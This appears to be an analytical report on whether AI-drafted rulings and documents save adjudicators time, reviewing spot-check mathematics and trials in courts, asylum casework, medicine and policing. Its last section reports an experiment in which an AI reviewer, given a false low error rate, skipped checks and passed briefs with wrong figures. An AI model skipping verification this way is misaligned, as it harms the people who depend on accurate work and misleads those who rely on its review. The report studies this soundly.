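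The Social Security Administration requires a full check of the hearing recording only in some cases. Staff analysts prepare cases for its Appeals Council, which reviews judges' decisions from disability hearings. Under the agency's *Recording Audit Requirements* (2016), an analyst must listen to the entire recording if someone alleges that the hearing was unfair, if the analyst recommends a new decision that is less than fully favorable to the claimant, or if the adjudicator asks for it. If the claimant objects to the handling of particular testimony, the analyst must listen to the relevant portions. In other cases the analyst only has to make sure that the recording is audible. The agency, which was working without AI drafts, thus reserved the full check for cases where the claimant has more to lose.

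Reading the hearing record doesn't change how much time AI saves if rulings written with and without AI both require it. Suppose a referee needs 15 minutes to write a simple ruling and five minutes to read an AI draft of it. If the referee relies on memory and notes in both cases, AI saves ten minutes. If the referee first spends 38 minutes reading the transcript of the one-hour hearing in both cases, the totals are 53 and 43 minutes, and AI still saves ten minutes. Correcting the draft would reduce the saving in either case.

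This is a good reply to critics who count the time for a full check only against the AI, but it assumes that memory protects the claimant equally well under both methods, which is doubtful. A referee who writes a ruling has to recall the evidence to produce each finding, and may remember the phone bill while writing the sentence about notice. Reading a finished paragraph on notice doesn't require that recall, so a referee who checks an AI draft may need to reread more of the record to give the claimant the same protection.

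On the other hand, referees also leave things out. The tool takes in the whole transcript, so its draft may include testimony that a referee would have forgotten after three weeks. Reading times don't show which method leads to more omissions in the rulings claimants receive, so that would have to be measured separately.

### What a spot check can find

If a full check takes too long, an adjudicator could spot-check the draft instead. Suppose a draft contains 40 statements and one is false. An adjudicator who checks eight at random has a 20% chance of finding the error. With two false statements, the chance of finding at least one rises to 36%. To have a 90% chance of finding a single error, the adjudicator would have to check 36 of the 40 statements.

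Suppose an office produces 100 such drafts, of which 90 contain no false statements and ten contain one each. Checking eight random statements in every draft will catch about two of the ten bad drafts. The office then issues the other 98 unchanged, and about eight of those (8%) contain an error, compared with 10% of all drafts before the check.

Random spot checks take as much time per error found as a full check. At a minute per statement, the office would find two errors in 800 minutes, or one every 400 minutes. Checking all 4,000 statements would take 4,000 minutes and find all ten errors, which is the same rate.

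Adjudicators can do better than this by choosing what to check. If eight of the 40 statements decide the case, checking those eight will catch any false statement among them, and an error in the other 32 may do little harm. But the adjudicator has to pick the right eight. In the warehouse worker's draft, the sentence about the January warning looks like background, yet it could damage her credibility on everything else.

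When a full check is too expensive, one option Williams lists is for the lawyer to verify what they can, accept the remaining risk and sign. The lawyer may then face sanctions if an error gets through. When a referee makes the same choice, most of the risk falls on the claimant, who had no say in it.

### A passed check means less in a longer ruling

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, worked out how much confidence a passed spot check should give. In their model, a document contains *n* statements. It is either reliable, with no false statements, or unreliable, with *f* false ones. A reviewer checks *b* statements at random and passes the document if all of them are true. The chance that an unreliable document passes is

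$$q = \frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}}$$

which is the number of ways to pick *b* statements while missing every false one, divided by the number of ways to pick any *b* statements. If *p* is the probability that the document was reliable before the check, then the probability that it is reliable after passing is

$$\text{PVP} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

The Predictive Value of Pass is the probability that a document that passes the check is reliable. Suppose that half of all documents are reliable, that the unreliable ones contain two false statements each, and that the reviewer always checks five statements. If a document has ten statements, passing raises the probability that it is reliable from 50% to 82%. If it has 80, passing raises the probability only to 53%, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from the check. Yet the overall pass rate is 94% for the longer documents, compared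 with 61% for the shorter ones, and an agency could easily mistake that increase for an improvement in quality.

To keep the probability that the document is reliable at 80% or higher, the reviewer has to check five statements out of ten, or 40 out of 80. In the model, signing is worthwhile only if this probability is at least $L/(V+L)$, where *V* is the value of signing a reliable document and *L* is the loss from signing an unreliable one. If the loss is nine times the value, the threshold is 90%, and the reviewer has to check seven statements out of ten, or 53 out of 80.

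Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on documents they assembled from public collections of labeled true and false claims, and the results matched it closely. A close match was expected because the checks were simulated, random and never mistaken. The test confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about human reviewers.

A more serious problem is that long rulings may not fit the model. The effect is strong only if the number of false statements stays at two as the document grows. When Bańka and Chudziak instead kept a fifth of the statements in every unreliable document false as length increased, the value of a pass fell only from 82% to 76%. Drafts from a good current AI model are probably closer to the case with few errors, where a spot check is weakest.

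The model assumes that long documents are as likely to be reliable as short ones, which is too favorable to long ones. If each statement instead had an independent 1% chance of being false, a ruling with ten statements would have no false statements 90% of the time, and one with 80 statements only 45% of the time. Checking five statements and finding nothing wrong would raise these figures to 95% and 47%.

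The model also covers only statements in the document. A referee who checked every sentence of the draft ruling in the warehouse worker's case would find that the worker never "admitted" receiving a warning, but could correct that error and sign without opening page 14 of the worker's exhibits.

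## What did trials with adjudicators and reviewers find?

Three studies measured how people reviewed or decided cases with AI help, but none had anyone check a complete AI-drafted ruling against a hearing record. In Los Angeles, law students who reviewed debt cases with AI recommendations were faster and more accurate. British asylum officials and Pakistani judges also seemed to get through their work faster, but those results are much less certain.

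### Debt cases in Los Angeles

If a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant doesn't respond, the court can decide for the company without a hearing, which is called a default judgment. Only 6% of defendants respond to debt suits at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so usually only the court's staff will notice if a claim is too old or too high. They review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year, and the average file has about 55 pages.

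Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool they had designed with the court's judges and attorneys. For each of seven legal requirements, a language model picks out relevant quotes and tables from the file, and software discards any that don't actually appear there. The model then gives a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation and links to the quoted pages, and the reviewer makes the decision.

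The researchers recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the recommendations. Both groups had the same checklist, and each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. A decision counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three trained research assistants who had reviewed the case independently.

Students without AI judged 88% of the requirements correctly and spent about 49 seconds on each. With AI, they judged 94% correctly and spent about 37 seconds. In relative terms, accuracy was 6.0% higher and time per requirement was 25.9% lower. Over the seven requirements in a case, that saves about a minute and a half.

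| Requirement | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | AI alone | Time saved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the company sued in time | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Companies that have owned the debt since | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
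| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Amount requested no higher than in the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three requirements. The time savings were significant for all except ownership of the debt and the debtor's agreement. The tool helped students most when they would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact, because it had found the passage and they only had to confirm it. It helped less with ownership of the debt, which took more reasoning to trace, and with the debtor's agreement, because the evidence was usually in one place.

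### Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms

A reviewer can miss a defect or raise a false alarm by rejecting a requirement that the company has met. The published rates allow the two kinds of mistake to be counted separately. Each group's results cover 204 case reviews, with 89 defects in total. Students without AI found 67 of these, and students with AI found 75. The AI group therefore missed eight fewer defects, but it made about 76 fewer mistakes overall, so roughly 68 of the mistakes it avoided were false alarms. On the date of last payment, for example, false alarms fell from about 42 without AI to 23 with it, while missed defects fell from three to one.

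A false alarm delays the company and makes work for the court, whereas a missed defect can lead to a garnishment of the debtor's wages that the law doesn't allow. The relevant result for escaped errors, meaning errors still in a ruling when the court or agency issues it, is the rise from 67 to 75. Worledge and colleagues caution that there were too few defects for firm conclusions. Most of the improvement came from a single requirement, that the company ask for no more than it had claimed in its complaint. Students with AI noticed 17 of the 18 violations, and students without AI noticed 11. On the debtor's address, students with AI found one defect fewer than students without it.

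### What happened when the AI was wrong

About 7% of the tool's recommendations were wrong, or roughly 100 across the 204 reviews. The students caught most of these, but they accepted some on requirements that students without AI had judged correctly in the same case. The tool therefore apparently led some reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. This happened across the requirements, though in only a few cases for each. The gains from following correct recommendations were larger than the losses from these mistakes.

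Students with AI made about 90 mistakes in total. If they corrected more than half of the tool's roughly 100 errors, they left at most about 50 uncorrected, so the other 40 or more mistakes must have come from overruling correct recommendations.

This is good evidence that the students were really checking, since a student who accepted everything would have made exactly the tool's errors. But they introduced at least three new mistakes for every four they corrected, and ended up only about one percentage point more accurate than the tool alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Some of the apparent mistakes may be faults in the answer key. On five of the seven requirements, two research assistants who reviewed the same case disagreed 3% to 12% of the time before the third one voted.

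### How often the court erred without AI

The researchers also audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10%, the court should have awarded less than the company asked for. In 32%, it should have required the company to correct its papers first.

The researchers had sampled 92 of these cases from all requests for a default judgment, whether or not the court had granted them. The court had granted all 92, including six with defects that should have prevented judgment. The students were much stricter and, even without AI, rejected eight of the 11 defective cases they reviewed.

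The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, or 14 pages a minute. Nobody can read that fast, so they must be looking up a few points in each file. The research assistants who produced the answer key took 14 minutes per case.

Students with AI took a little over four minutes to check the seven requirements, slightly longer than the attorneys take now. The attorneys have far more practice and might use the tool faster. If they used it as the students did, the court would save no time but would probably make far fewer mistakes. The 25.9% saving is relative to students who had a checklist and up to ten minutes, and the court gives its staff neither.

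The students were new to the work and used the tool for one session, so the study can't show whether people check less after months of accurate recommendations. If 66 students review 12 cases each, they produce 792 reviews, but the analysis covers only 408, and the researchers don't seem to explain the difference. They are planning a year-long study with the court, which should be more informative about the court's own staff.

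### Asylum interviews in Britain

In 2024 the British Home Office piloted two tools with the caseworkers who decide asylum claims. One summarizes the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarizes official information about conditions in the applicant's country. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes less (32%) to review a transcript, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. The second tool saved 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while the caseworker was writing the decision.

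The summary pilot had two eight-week phases. The tool was used by 60 caseworkers in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase had a comparison group of 15. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. In the search pilot, 50 caseworkers with the tool logged 270 cases, and 30 without it logged 214.

The caseworkers recorded their own times, and the Home Office reported no random assignment. With 15 people, there is a real risk that the comparison group included slower readers or harder cases, which would look like a time saving. The search pilot's figure is probably more reliable because its comparison group was larger and its two groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum.

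At the average reading speed of 238 words per minute, a person can read about 11,700 words in 49 minutes, which would be most of a 50-page transcript. So the caseworkers may still have read the interview once and used the summary instead of reading it again. Users described the summary as a refresher, which is consistent with this. However, Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI summaries of legal complaints saved no time, while AI highlighting of the original text saved 30%. Some of the caseworkers also reported saving very little time, because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript the information came from.

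### Specialists had checked every summary first

Technical specialists reviewed each summary for accuracy before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% because of inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The 23 minutes doesn't include the specialists' time.

Suppose the specialists reviewed 100 summaries and passed 91. At 23 minutes for each summary passed, the caseworkers would save 2,093 minutes, or about 21 minutes per summary reviewed. If the specialists took longer than that on average, the pilot took more of the Home Office's time than it saved. A specialist has to look at the transcript to find missing information, and reading 50 pages of 250 words would take about 53 minutes. Many transcripts may be shorter, and the specialists may have skimmed, but the summaries quite possibly saved no time overall.

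The Home Office could reasonably answer that the vetting was a precaution for the pilot and wouldn't continue afterwards. But without it, about one summary in 11 would reach a caseworker with an error or a gap, if the tool were no better than in 2024. The caseworker would then either spend time finding the problem or miss it. Caseworkers in the pilot who knew that a specialist had approved every summary also had good reason to check less carefully than they would in ordinary use.

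Removing the bad summaries may have made the saving look larger in another way. A confused or contradictory interview is harder to summarize and takes longer to review. If the removed cases were of this kind, and their times didn't count toward the tool's average, the tool's remaining cases were easier than the comparison group's.

The Home Office had a sample of decisions reviewed with its usual quality assurance tool to see whether they had got worse. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and no decision failed for a reason related to the AI. This is mildly reassuring, but the Home Office did not publish the sample size or the pass rates, so a moderate fall in quality could have gone unnoticed. The survey figures are also weaker evidence than they appear, because only 26 users replied. The 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries amount to about six people.

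### What the Home Office has rolled out since

Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that all asylum caseworkers got the policy search in July 2025. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organization, had expected the summary tool to follow in January 2026, but it started on April 27. A week earlier, Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) was asked in Parliament about error rates, and his written answer, *Asylum*, gave the 9% from the 2024 pilot. The Home Office therefore seems to have had no newer figure to publish.

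Another member of Parliament asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris cited routine quality checks, a planned feedback process and the rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. He didn't mention specialists vetting each summary beforehand, so that safeguard has probably ended.

Alsherif and Deen, who want the Home Office to suspend both tools, object that caseworkers don't have to verify the AI's output against the original material. This is compatible with what Norris told Parliament, because a caseworker can read a whole transcript without comparing the summary with it. But the requirement to read every transcript in full makes the 23-minute saving harder to explain, because a summary can then spare caseworkers only rereading and searching. Applicants don't see the summaries of their own interviews,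 so they can't catch the errors either.

### Pakistan's JudgeGPT

The largest trial by far took place in Pakistan's trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built a chatbot called JudgeGPT that searches about 129,000 Pakistani court opinions and statutes and cites the passages it uses. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups. A targeted training taught judges how to use JudgeGPT in their work and check its answers, while a generic course covered law and technology.

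| Group | Judges | Start of training | Logins per judge after 40 weeks | Prompts per judge after 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | March 2024, September 2024 or February 2025 | Nearly 60 | More than 200 |
| JudgeGPT with generic training | 180 | February 2025 | About 20 | Fewer than 50 |
| Generic training only | 182 | February 2025 | None | None |

The main result is that a district with a median share of judges in the targeted program, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average. The researchers did not directly measure time saved per case. Judges with JudgeGPT reported the same workload and the same hours of legal research as the others. If they did resolve more cases, they presumably spent less time on each.

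Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district and not by judge, so the researchers couldn't simply compare the three groups. They calculated what share of each district's judges belonged to the first 487 to receive targeted training, in March 2024. They then tested whether districts with a higher share had a larger increase in resolved cases in 2024, compared with 2021 to 2023. In simplified form, the model is

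$$Y_{it} = \beta \,(\text{Share}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \gamma_i + \theta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where *Y* is the number of cases that district *i* resolved in year *t*, Post is 1 in 2024 and 0 before, *γ* captures lasting differences between districts, and *θ* captures changes that affected all districts in the same year. The full version also controls for the number of judges and vacancies. The estimate of *β* is 9,239, the predicted number of additional cases if a district went from no trained judges to all of them. A fifth of 9,239 is 1,848.

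### Is the 6.3% credible?

If training a fifth of the judges raises a district's output by 6.3%, each of those judges must resolve about 32% more cases, unless their colleagues speed up too. Judges in the trial decided 115 cases a month on average, or about 27 a week, and those with targeted training sent JudgeGPT about five prompts a week. That is roughly one prompt for every five cases, which seems too few to make a judge a third more productive.

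The exposure measure also looks odd. A share can't be larger than 1, but in the summary statistics of Mehmood and colleagues, the share of trained judges has a mean of 1.68, a standard deviation of 4.9 and a maximum of 48. This may be a mistake in that table alone, since in the text they give the standard deviation as 0.20, which is plausible for a share.

The estimate's reported standard error of 600 suggests that the problem goes further. The model leaves unexplained variation of about 17,000 cases per district and year. Given that variation, an exposure measure with a standard deviation of 0.20 should give a standard error of roughly 9,000, and one with a standard deviation of 4.9 should give roughly 400. This calculation is rough because it treats the noise as equal in all districts, but the reported figure is much closer to 400. If the researchers did use the larger numbers, a few districts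 with extreme values largely determine the result, and the 6.3% for a median district is an extrapolation from them. If they used true shares, the real uncertainty may be so large that the estimate can't be distinguished from zero.

The timing also makes the estimate harder to interpret. Pakistan's courts closed 50% more cases in 2024 than in 2023, and most of that increase can't have come from the 487 judges who had a chatbot. The model subtracts the average increase, but in such a year the number of closed cases would rise by much more in large districts than in small ones. If a district's exposure to the tool is related to its size, that difference could look like an effect of the tool.

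A district's exposure also wasn't entirely random. According to the trial's analysis plan, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up in the first round, and the researchers randomly drew 487 of them to start in March. But the number of volunteers in each district wasn't random, and districts with many volunteers may have been the ones already trying hardest to modernize. The other 492 got access in September 2024, so they may also have contributed to that year's results.

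In the study's favor, exposed districts looked similar to the others before the trial, and the estimate stayed positive whichever region the researchers left out. It also stayed positive when they used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of the share, although with full controls it was then not quite statistically significant. So JudgeGPT may well have helped judges resolve more cases, but the 6.3% figure deserves little confidence.

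It is unknown whether JudgeGPT speeds up judges who receive only generic training, because they got access in February 2025 and the study's court records end in December 2024. They used the tool much less, so a smaller effect seems likely.

### Do appeals show whether the rulings were right?

To check whether faster decisions were more often wrong, the researchers also looked at appeals within the trial courts. In districts with more trained judges, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1% of the average of 19. The researchers take this as a sign that quality didn't suffer.

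The appeal rate is a weak test of quality, particularly in the first year. When a court starts resolving more cases, some of the resulting appeals arrive only the next year, so the rate can fall for a while even if the rulings are no better. Many people who receive a wrong ruling also never appeal, because they lack the money or don't notice the error. The researchers acknowledge that reversals by higher courts would be more informative but may take several years to appear.

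The researchers also asked a language model to compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. It preferred the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, against 42% for judges without access, though the statistical evidence for a difference was weak. Two Pakistani lawyers who judged a sample agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The model and the lawyers judged clarity, reasoning and the presentation of facts but did not compare the opinions with the case evidence, so a well-written opinion with a false finding could have scored highly.

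### What the judges asked for

In the chat logs, general legal questions made up about 40% of an average judge's conversations with JudgeGPT. In 17%, the judge wanted help improving their own text, and in 15% they wanted new text, such as a draft order. In about 18%, they left the outcome, the reasoning or the writing of an opinion to the AI with little guidance. Those conversations are the closest any of the three studies came to Nevada's system, but the researchers did not report separately how long judges took to check the resulting drafts or what errors remained in them.

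Judges with targeted training asked fewer open-ended legal questions than those with generic training, and more often asked for text improvements and summaries. Judges had been warned in the course that open questions were especially likely to produce invented answers. Answers to open questions are also hard to verify, because the judge has to research the law to check them. A judge who asks for better grammar in their own paragraph can confirm in seconds that its meaning hasn't changed.

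This change could explain how a chatbot might save time even with careful checking, since the judges learned to use it for tasks that are quick to check. Summaries fit that explanation less well, because a judge can't tell from a summary what it leaves out, and the specialists in Britain rejected one in 11 summaries.

### Has anyone tested a complete AI-drafted ruling?

No published trial seems to have measured the time adjudicators spent and the errors they missed when checking complete AI-drafted rulings line by line against hearing records. The tools in Los Angeles and Britain don't write rulings, and JudgeGPT drafts one only if a judge asks.

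Other researchers have tested AI as the decision-maker, without a human check. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 U.S. federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. It applied precedent correctly and, unlike the judges, wasn't swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), experts graded judgments that three models had written for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The best model scored 37 out of 100, and none passed. Today's models are far better than those three. Neither experiment measured how long a person would need to find a draft's mistakes.

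A study with Dutch court clerks may come closer. *LLMs in the Dutch courthouse*, a master's thesis by Lijcklama à Nijeholt (2025) at Delft University of Technology, examines how far a language model can reduce the clerks' workload, but covers only one of their tasks. In its within-subject experiment, the same clerks worked under each condition, so differences in personal speed matter less than in the British pilots. The university embargoed the results until June 20, 2026, and no findings seem to have circulated since.

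Without a direct trial, the best available figure for checking individual statements comes from Los Angeles, where students took 37 seconds per requirement with the relevant passage in front of them. At that speed, a referee could check a draft with 40 statements in about 25 minutes, within Nevada's estimate of 10 to 30 minutes. But the students were looking for dates and amounts in documents. Deciding whether a worker "admitted" something at a hearing takes more thought, and the 25 minutes doesn't include looking for what the draft left out.

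The specialists in the British pilot looked for what was missing, which is much closer to a full check than anything the caseworkers had to do. But the Home Office didn't report how long the specialists took.

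## Do the savings come from reviewing less?

Sometimes they do. Consultants who used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly finished sooner than colleagues without it and were wrong more often. An AI reviewer with a wrong estimate of how often drafts contain errors also became faster and less accurate. But most of the doctors and police officers who worked from AI drafts saved little or no time, which suggests few were simply approving what the AI had written.

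### Three ways to save minutes

An adjudicator's clock time, the minutes from the end of the hearing to signing the ruling, can fall for three reasons. The adjudicator may write less, because the draft already contains most of the text. They may check faster, for example if a link opens the right page of the transcript. Or they may check less, by comparing fewer statements with the record or never opening it.

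Timing alone can't distinguish faster checking from less checking. Suppose a draft has 40 statements and each normally takes a minute to check. One referee has links to the evidence and checks all 40 at half a minute each. Another has no links and checks only 20. Both finish in 20 minutes. If ten drafts contain one false statement each, the first referee should catch all ten errors and the second about five. Writing less shouldn't change how many errors a referee catches, provided the referee still checks everything. In practice it might, because writing a finding also prompts the referee to recall the evidence.

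Overall error rates can also be misleading. If AI drafts contain fewer errors than the rulings people write themselves, an office could stop checking altogether and still issue fewer errors than before, though more than if it had kept checking. To find out whether people are checking less, researchers have to count how many of the errors in the drafts remained in the final rulings. Few have done so, so much of the evidence is indirect.

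### Doctors spent longer reading

Doctors who use AI-drafted replies to patients' messages do a small version of the referee's job, because they can compare each draft with the medical record before sending it. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health in 2023. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get GPT-4's drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and used 70 colleagues without drafts as a further comparison.

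Across 10,679 replies, physicians with access to drafts spent 21.8% longer reading before they began to reply, and their replies were 17.9% longer. They spent 5.9% less time on the reply itself, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. In the group that started first, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. The median reply time fell from 70 seconds to 60 in the first three weeks and was 65 in the next three. So the extra reading offset at least half of any time the physicians saved on writing.

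Five extra seconds isn't enough to read a typical draft, though. Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce a 103-word draft, which would take about 26 seconds to read at the average adult speed. Some physicians may have read the draft only after clicking to start from it, and the software counted that reading as reply time. Others probably ignored the drafts. The researchers didn't count errors, so the study can't show whether physicians who used a draft checked it.

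Other early studies suggest that doctors often didn't use the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 of them. Garcia and colleagues found that clinicians used a fifth of the drafts and that their reading, writing and reply times didn't change. Their scores for workload and exhaustion did fall, so a tool can apparently make work feel easier without saving time. Afshar and colleagues found that clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. This is some evidence that clinicians weren't approving drafts without checking them, but GPT-4 wrote these drafts, and doctors have less reason to edit the better ones that current models produce.

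Better models haven't entirely removed the problem. Researchers at Dartmouth analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, and compared the real replies with drafts from several models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. They concluded that mistakes in the drafts can slow doctors down, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

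*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a 2026 study of a network of emergency departments, found that clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-assisted note. Typing that much takes more than three and a half minutes at 40 words a minute, but they spent only 22 seconds less on editing. Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without AI, the median editing time was 19.2 minutes with it and 18.4 without, and the difference wasn't significant. They may have used the time they saved on typing to check and correct the draft, or typing may never have been what slowed them down.

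Clinicians in the same study nevertheless finished the AI-assisted notes for admitted patients 3.4 hours earlier, because they started them sooner. An agency that measured only turnaround would have reported a large saving, even though nobody spent less time on a note. Nevada's claim that turnaround fell by "up to 75%" could be true in the same way.

### Police reports took as long as before

In 2024 the body camera company Axon announced Draft One, a product that uses GPT-4 to write a police report from a camera's audio. Its press release quoted an officer as saying that colleagues who tested it spent 82% less time on reports. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested this claim in a randomized trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then used the police records system to measure the time between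 opening and submitting a report for 755 reports.

The researchers concluded that AI assistance saved no time, but their main estimate was very imprecise. It was a saving of 30 minutes on an average of 111, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from a saving of about 107 minutes to a loss of 48. That range includes even the 82% saving. The estimate was so noisy because a few reports stayed open for an extremely long time, presumably while officers did other things. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 47 minutes, but the actual figure was over 500.

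Their additional analyses are more informative. When they dropped the longest 5% of reports, officers with AI took three minutes longer than the other group's average of 47 minutes. The interval rules out a saving of more than about four minutes, but dropping those reports would hide any savings on them, so this isn't conclusive either. An analysis that kept every report but gave the extreme ones less weight rules out a saving of more than about 20%. Draft One clearly didn't save anything close to 82% in Manchester, but it could have saved a little time.

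Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many officers already use templates for common incidents, and much of the work on a report is entering data about each person and piece of evidence, which Draft One didn't do. Referees have less data to enter, and most of a ruling is text, so AI drafting may save them more time than it saved the police.

Limited later evidence on police reports points the same way. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that a different AI tool, piloted by Hertfordshire Constabulary in England, added 18.5 minutes per incident. This is according to Ian Adams, who led the Manchester study, as quoted by the ACLU, an American civil liberties organization.

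### Half the officers thought they had saved time

After the Manchester trial, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the officers and their supervisors for *Writing at the speed of hype*. Of the officers who had used Draft One, 48% said it saved them time. Their views of its speed didn't differ significantly from those of officers who hadn't used it in the trial, so they may have based their belief more on expectation than on experience.

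In the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams called the officers' belief that the tool saved them time "empirically not true" and attributed it to confirmation bias. That goes a bit too far, because an average saving near zero could mean that half of the officers saved time and the other half lost it. But Adams is right to advise police chiefs that staff saying they love the tool and that it saves time isn't good evidence that it does. The same applies to judges' enthusiasm and to department officials' estimates of how long a referee's check will take.

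Another guest on the podcast, Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist at the research institute RTI International, described the temptation to skim a report that "reads better than anything I could write". An officer who skims such a report reviews little besides its style.

Adams and other researchers later looked for signs of this in finished reports. They asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports from a randomized trial, including 20 for which officers had used Draft One. The supervisors weren't told which reports involved AI, and they guessed no better than chance. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but approved about 22% of both kinds.

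The accuracy result is only suggestive. It barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.038), and the supervisors rated six qualities, so one result like this could be chance. The AI-assisted reports did score lower on all six, but people who dislike a report tend to mark it down on everything. The ratings also reflect how accurate a report seemed, and a report can seem accurate and still contradict the camera footage. If the result is right, though, officers who reviewed AI drafts left more mistakes in them without saving measurable time, which suggests that checking less carefully doesn't always produce a measurable saving.

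The identical approval rates are worrying for agencies that plan to add a second reviewer. The supervisors rejected more than three-quarters of the reports, but they didn't reject the ones they considered less accurate more often. Draft One works from a transcript, so it can't describe what an officer saw but didn't say aloud. The supervisors noticed that the AI-assisted reports were less complete, yet approved them as often as the others.

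### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a task in advance because GPT-4 handled it badly, though it looked like ordinary consulting work. They gave it to consultants with and without the model. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, reports the results.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
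| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

Less checking would produce this pattern. Writing less explains why the consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner, but not why so many more of them were wrong. The group that also got an overview of prompting was both the fastest and the least accurate. The overview was presumably meant to help them use GPT-4 well, but perhaps it made them trust the model more.

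Another possible explanation is that GPT-4's arguments for its wrong answers were so plausible that consultants who did check them still agreed. Lijo also points out that a wrong answer has little consequence in an experiment, so a consultant who knew exactly how unreliable the model was might still not have bothered to check. The published data can't distinguish this last explanation from over-trust, which means believing drafts are wrong less often than they are.

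Whatever the reason for the saving, it was not worth the extra errors. Lijo calculates the break-even error cost, which is how much time one error must later take up to cancel the saving. Consultants with GPT-4 and the overview saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the break-even was 47 minutes per additional wrong answer. For GPT-4 alone it was 49 minutes. In an unemployment appeal, the Board of Review would use up most of that time just reading a one-hour transcript, before anyone corrected the ruling or paid the claimant.

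The experiment used a 2023 model, and current models would probably do far better on the same task. But other cases are still hard for them, and those may also look like ordinary work.

### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

Nobody knows how reliable the consultants thought GPT-4 was. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Lijo controlled what it was told about the drafts by writing its instructions. The model reviewed one-page briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. It could look up the companies' official filings one line at a time, so checking every figure in a brief took nine lookups. In the instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client counted as ten hours.

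In the main test, 12 of the 40 briefs contained a wrong figure, an error rate of 30%. When the instructions gave the true rate, the model checked thoroughly and let no wrong figure through. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and let nine of the 12 wrong figures through, so 22.5% of briefs reached the client with a wrong figure.

All of the damage came from checking less, because the model corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error. It saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, based on the times set in its instructions, but the errors it missed added 135 minutes per brief.

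The model's choice to skip the check made sense given the false error rate of 3%. A full check took 27 minutes, and at that rate signing without one would lose an average of 18 minutes. At the true rate of 30%, signing without a check would lose an average of three hours. Lijo's mathematical model of checking predicts the same pattern for any reviewer who weighs the time a check takes against the consequences of a missed error.

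A warning barely helped. In another version, Lijo told the model to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, but it still missed seven of the 12 wrong figures. In 26 of 40 reviews, it labelled the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment tested one AI model that was given explicit prices, so it is not direct evidence about people. Referees have no such prices, and many would check drafts out of professional duty even if they expected to find nothing. A referee who has found no mistake in the last 50 drafts may also check less than the arithmetic justifies, out of boredom. The experiment does show that a reviewer can become faster and less accurate without being lazy or careless, if it relies on a wrong number.

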